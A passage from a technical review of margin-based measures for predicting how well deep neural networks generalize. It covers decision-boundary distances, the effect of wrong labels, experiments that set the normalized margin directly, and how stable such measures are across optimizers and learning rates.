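| Network-in-Network, SVHN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
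| Fully connected with batch normalization, CINIC-10 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Fully connected without it, CINIC-10 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Network-in-Network, flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Network-in-Network, pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| VGG, Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
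| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The last column is Mouton and colleagues' own measure. They search for the decision boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most, which they find by principal component analysis. They restrict the search because almost every image has a boundary nearby, but reaching it often requires a change that would never occur in real data. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are always black, so a boundary that one can cross only by brightening them has no effect on real digits.

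The constrained first-order distance formula divides the logit difference by the length of only the part of the gradient difference that lies in the chosen directions. If the logit difference is 6 and the gradient difference is (3, 4), the ordinary distance is 6/5 = 1.2. If only the first direction counts, the distance is 6/3 = 2. The algorithm repeats this step, usually 2 to 10 times, until it reaches a point close to the boundary.

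To check the explanation, they measured distances in successive sets of ten directions, each accounting for less of the variation between images than the one before. The correlation fell gradually in the two groups they examined and eventually became negative.

The constrained distance has weaknesses too. In the first group of the table, the relationship between distance and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and those with six, so comparing distances across the two depths can mislead. On the fully connected networks without batch normalization, the constrained distance predicted accuracy less well than the ordinary distance. Even in these cases, Mouton and colleagues never saw a network with a large constrained distance and low accuracy.

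Mouton and colleagues also tested a normalized logit margin developed by Chuang and colleagues. On the competition's four final groups, scored by conditional mutual information on a scale of 0 to 100, it averaged 6.5, compared with 27.3 for the constrained distance and 22.9 for the winning team's best method. Logit margins take much less computation, but on these networks they predicted performance on new data much less well. None of the distance results depends on a tolerance, because Mouton and colleagues used the mean.

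Widening a margin during training does not necessarily improve accuracy on new data either. Mouton and colleagues point out that the training method of Elsayed and colleagues increased the distance to the boundary without significantly improving test accuracy.

### Wrong labels and noisy images

Wrong labels reduce the distance from training images to the decision boundary. If two training images have different labels and the network predicts both labels, a decision boundary must lie between them, so neither image can be farther from the boundary than from the other image. *The Missing Margin* (2023) uses the distance to the nearest image with a different label as an upper limit on the margin. Corrupting some of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 sharply lowered this limit for many images, including correctly labelled ones, because a cat labelled "dog" can lie close to many correctly labelled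 cats.

The same argument limits logit margins once we take the network's Lipschitz constant L into account. Suppose two images at distance d have different labels and margins M₁ and M₂. Between the two images, the difference between the two labels' logits must change by at least M₁ + M₂, but it can change by at most √2·L·d. Therefore

M₁ + M₂ ≤ √2 · L · d.

If both margins are 10 and the images are 5 apart, L must be at least 2.8. If a wrong label gives different labels to images only 0.5 apart, L must be at least 28 with the same margins. So a network can learn wrong labels without reducing its logit margins, but its scores have to change faster. This would explain why Bartlett and colleagues could separate true from random labels only after normalizing the margins.

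Mislabelled images can reduce the margins of correctly labelled neighbours, so a tolerance ε just above the share of wrong labels may exclude the mislabelled images but not all of these neighbours.

Noise in the images has a different effect. In networks trained with some noisy inputs, the noisy images were closer to the boundary than the clean ones. *The Missing Margin* offers a less certain explanation for this than for the effect of wrong labels. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) also found that different kinds of noise can affect a network's overall margin very differently. A low margin might therefore reflect wrong labels, noisy images or a poorly trained network.

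### Setting the normalized margin directly

All the studies so far observe margins that training happens to produce. Farhang and colleagues set the normalized margin themselves, which makes it easier to separate cause from correlation. Their method has three parts:

1. Rescale every input to the same length.
2. Train with a squared loss whose target is α for the correct label and 0 for the others, so that a loss of zero gives every example a margin of exactly α.
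3. After each training step, rescale the weights of every layer to a fixed Frobenius norm.

In ordinary conditions, the normalized margin tracked test accuracy closely. The evidence comes from two-layer networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits in three ways. The first varied the size of the random starting weights while keeping the target margin at 1, the second varied the target margin without constraining the weights, and the third controlled the normalized margin directly. When test accuracy was plotted against the target margin divided by the product of the layer norms, the three curves nearly coincided.

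*Distribution of Classification Margins* had also varied the size of the starting weights to produce networks of different quality. In the better networks, the sorted normalized margins were higher and rose more steeply from the lowest values. This correlation between margins and quality could be misleading if the starting weights affected margins and test error separately. The overlapping curves suggest that much of the starting weights' effect on test error comes through the normalized margin, at least in small networks.

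Quantile margins no longer predicted performance on new data when Farhang and colleagues trained networks in unusual ways, as in the random-label and confusion-set experiments described earlier. The network trained with the confusion set reached a test accuracy of 35%, compared with 81% for its counterpart.

Another experiment used only correct labels. The researchers drew random weights until a network classified five MNIST digits correctly, then trained a second network to give the same outputs on those digits. The two networks had almost identical normalized margins. Over 1,000 pairs at each width, the average test accuracies of the drawn and trained networks still differed significantly at some widths. Five digits is far fewer than a normal training set, but the result shows that how one finds a network can affect its test accuracy even when the margins and norms are nearly the same.

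To reconcile the two sets of results, they modelled the network as a random function that fits the training data. Its output at a new input is a signal proportional to the target margin γ plus noise proportional to σ^L, where σ sets the size of the weights and L is here the number of layers. The noise matters less as γ/σ^L, which corresponds to the normalized margin, increases. Some functions have large margins and still predict terribly on new data, but they are rare under the model, so researchers find them mainly by searching for them deliberately.

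In the model, averaging the outputs of m networks divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m, so averaging 25 networks should help about as much as multiplying the normalized margin by five. In an experiment that tested this prediction on telling odd digits from even ones, averages of many small-margin networks reached the accuracy of single large-margin networks.

### Similar test errors, different measures

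Zhang and Louis asked the opposite question, whether two networks that do equally well on new data have similar values of a measure. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with seven learning rates, two optimizers and two stopping rules, and repeated each combination with eight random seeds. They took pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most 1 percentage point and computed the median difference in the logarithm of each measure. Raising e to the power of that median gives the typical factor by which the measure differs within a pair.

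| Measure | Median difference in logarithm | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Inverse margin | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Path norm / margin | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms / margin | 65.3 | About 10²⁸ |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | About 10²⁸ |

The factors in the last two rows are enormous because differences multiply across layers. A threefold difference in each of 50 layers becomes a factor of 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³.

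The inverse margin was much more stable than any of these norms, but a typical difference of 23% can still reverse a ranking. The two networks in the earlier example, which swap ranks between the 5th and 10th percentiles, had margins that differed by only about 10% at those percentiles. Random seeds do not explain most of the variation. On the logarithmic scale, the inverse margin differed by 0.19 more between networks with different settings than between networks that differed only in the seed.

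The optimizer and learning rate can also change the shape of the inverse margin curve. With the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of 0.001, the inverse margin of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 fell smoothly as the training set grew. With a learning rate of 0.01, it stopped falling for a while and then fell again, although the accuracy curve had no such pause. For a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, Adam produced a bump at around 1,000 examples, while SGD with momentum produced a steady decline.

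Changing the learning rate could even reverse how the path norm responded to a harder task. Zhang and Louis made a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST harder by corrupting a growing share of its labels. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as that share grew, but at 0.1 it rose.

A measure can be stable without being useful. The number of parameters has a perfect score in the table because changing the optimizer does not change it, but its correlation with the gap in the 2019 study was −0.18. Zhang and Louis make the same point about their own test.

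They also discuss the objection that a good measure should perhaps depend on the optimizer, since different optimizers can produce different classifiers. They answer that a measure should change if and only if the predictions change. Networks with similar test errors can still make different predictions, since each can misclassify a different 8% of the images. But for networks with no training errors, equal test errors mean equal gaps, so a measure meant to rank networks by gap should give them similar values. The objection is stronger when the aim is to understand how the optimizer affects a network.

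### Growth after the data are fitted

One source of instability is that the logits keep growing when training continues after the network has fitted its data. For a two-label example with a margin of 5, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.0067. Doubling all the logits raises the margin to 10 and reduces the loss to 0.00005. The predictions stay the same, but the inverse margin falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

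Two networks trained for the same time can be at different stages of this process. In an experiment by Zhang and Louis with ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, SGD reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 passes through the data, and Adam after about 114. After that, the path norm declined slowly under SGD. Under Adam, it had already risen from about 0.01 toward 1 and kept growing, as did its ratio to the margin.

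Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies the growth of the logits while SGD restrains it, but they describe this only as a plausible mechanism. Their measurements of the inverse margin fit this explanation imperfectly. Under both optimizers, the inverse margin dropped early in training and then stayed near its lowest level, which suggests that the margins grew little relative to the norms. The ratio of the logits to the path norm would have stayed constant if both had grown by the same factor.

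Normalization layers also let a norm grow without the margin growing. Such a layer rescales its input to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by 10 leaves the logits and the margin unchanged but raises any norm that includes those weights. Dividing the norm by the margin corrects for the scale of the weights in the plain ReLU networks described earlier, where the margin rises with the weights, but not here. Zhang and Louis proved that, in networks whose output does not depend on the scale of the weights, a suitable schedule of rising learning rates produces exactly the same predictions at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. In their experiment on MNIST, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude, whether or not it was divided by the margin, while the test error hardly changed.

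Jiang and colleagues partly corrected for batch normalization by rewriting the network without it before computing the norm. The rewritten weights include the division by the standard deviation, so the factor of 10 cancels. Comparing networks at a matched point, such as the same loss or the first pass with 100% training accuracy, reduces the effect of later growth.

### Separating the norm from the quantile

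The norm accounts for the worst failures. Products of spectral norms ranked the 2019 networks in the wrong order with or without the margin, and the path norm was unstable in both forms. The path norm alone was slightly less stable than the path norm divided by the 10th-percentile margin, so replacing that margin with a constant would not make the ratio more stable.

When Farhang and colleagues gave every training example nearly the same margin, all the quantiles were nearly equal, so no choice of the tolerance ε could have distinguished the networks that generalized well from those that generalized poorly. Those experiments are evidence that the normalized margin does not fully explain generalization, at least for networks trained to make it fail.

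The inverse margin's weak score in 2019 is harder to explain. The measure leaves out the size of the weights, so it depends on the scale of the logits, and stopping all the networks at the same loss limited how much the margins could vary. The 10th percentile may also have been the wrong one to use. Zhu and colleagues found that much higher quantiles followed the test error during some training runs, while the quantum study favoured percentiles below the median. The 2019 scores for CIFAR-10 cover only one percentile, so they can't show whether another would have done better.

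The competition networks that Mouton and colleagues used would allow a direct test of how much the tolerance ε matters, since they are public and all have a training loss near zero. A researcher could compute each network's margins once, normalize them in a few different ways, and compare the rank correlations for ε from 0.001 to 0.5. The tolerance would matter little for these networks if the correlation changed much more with the normalization than with ε, but if it changed mainly with ε, using the 10th percentile would need a better justification than convention.
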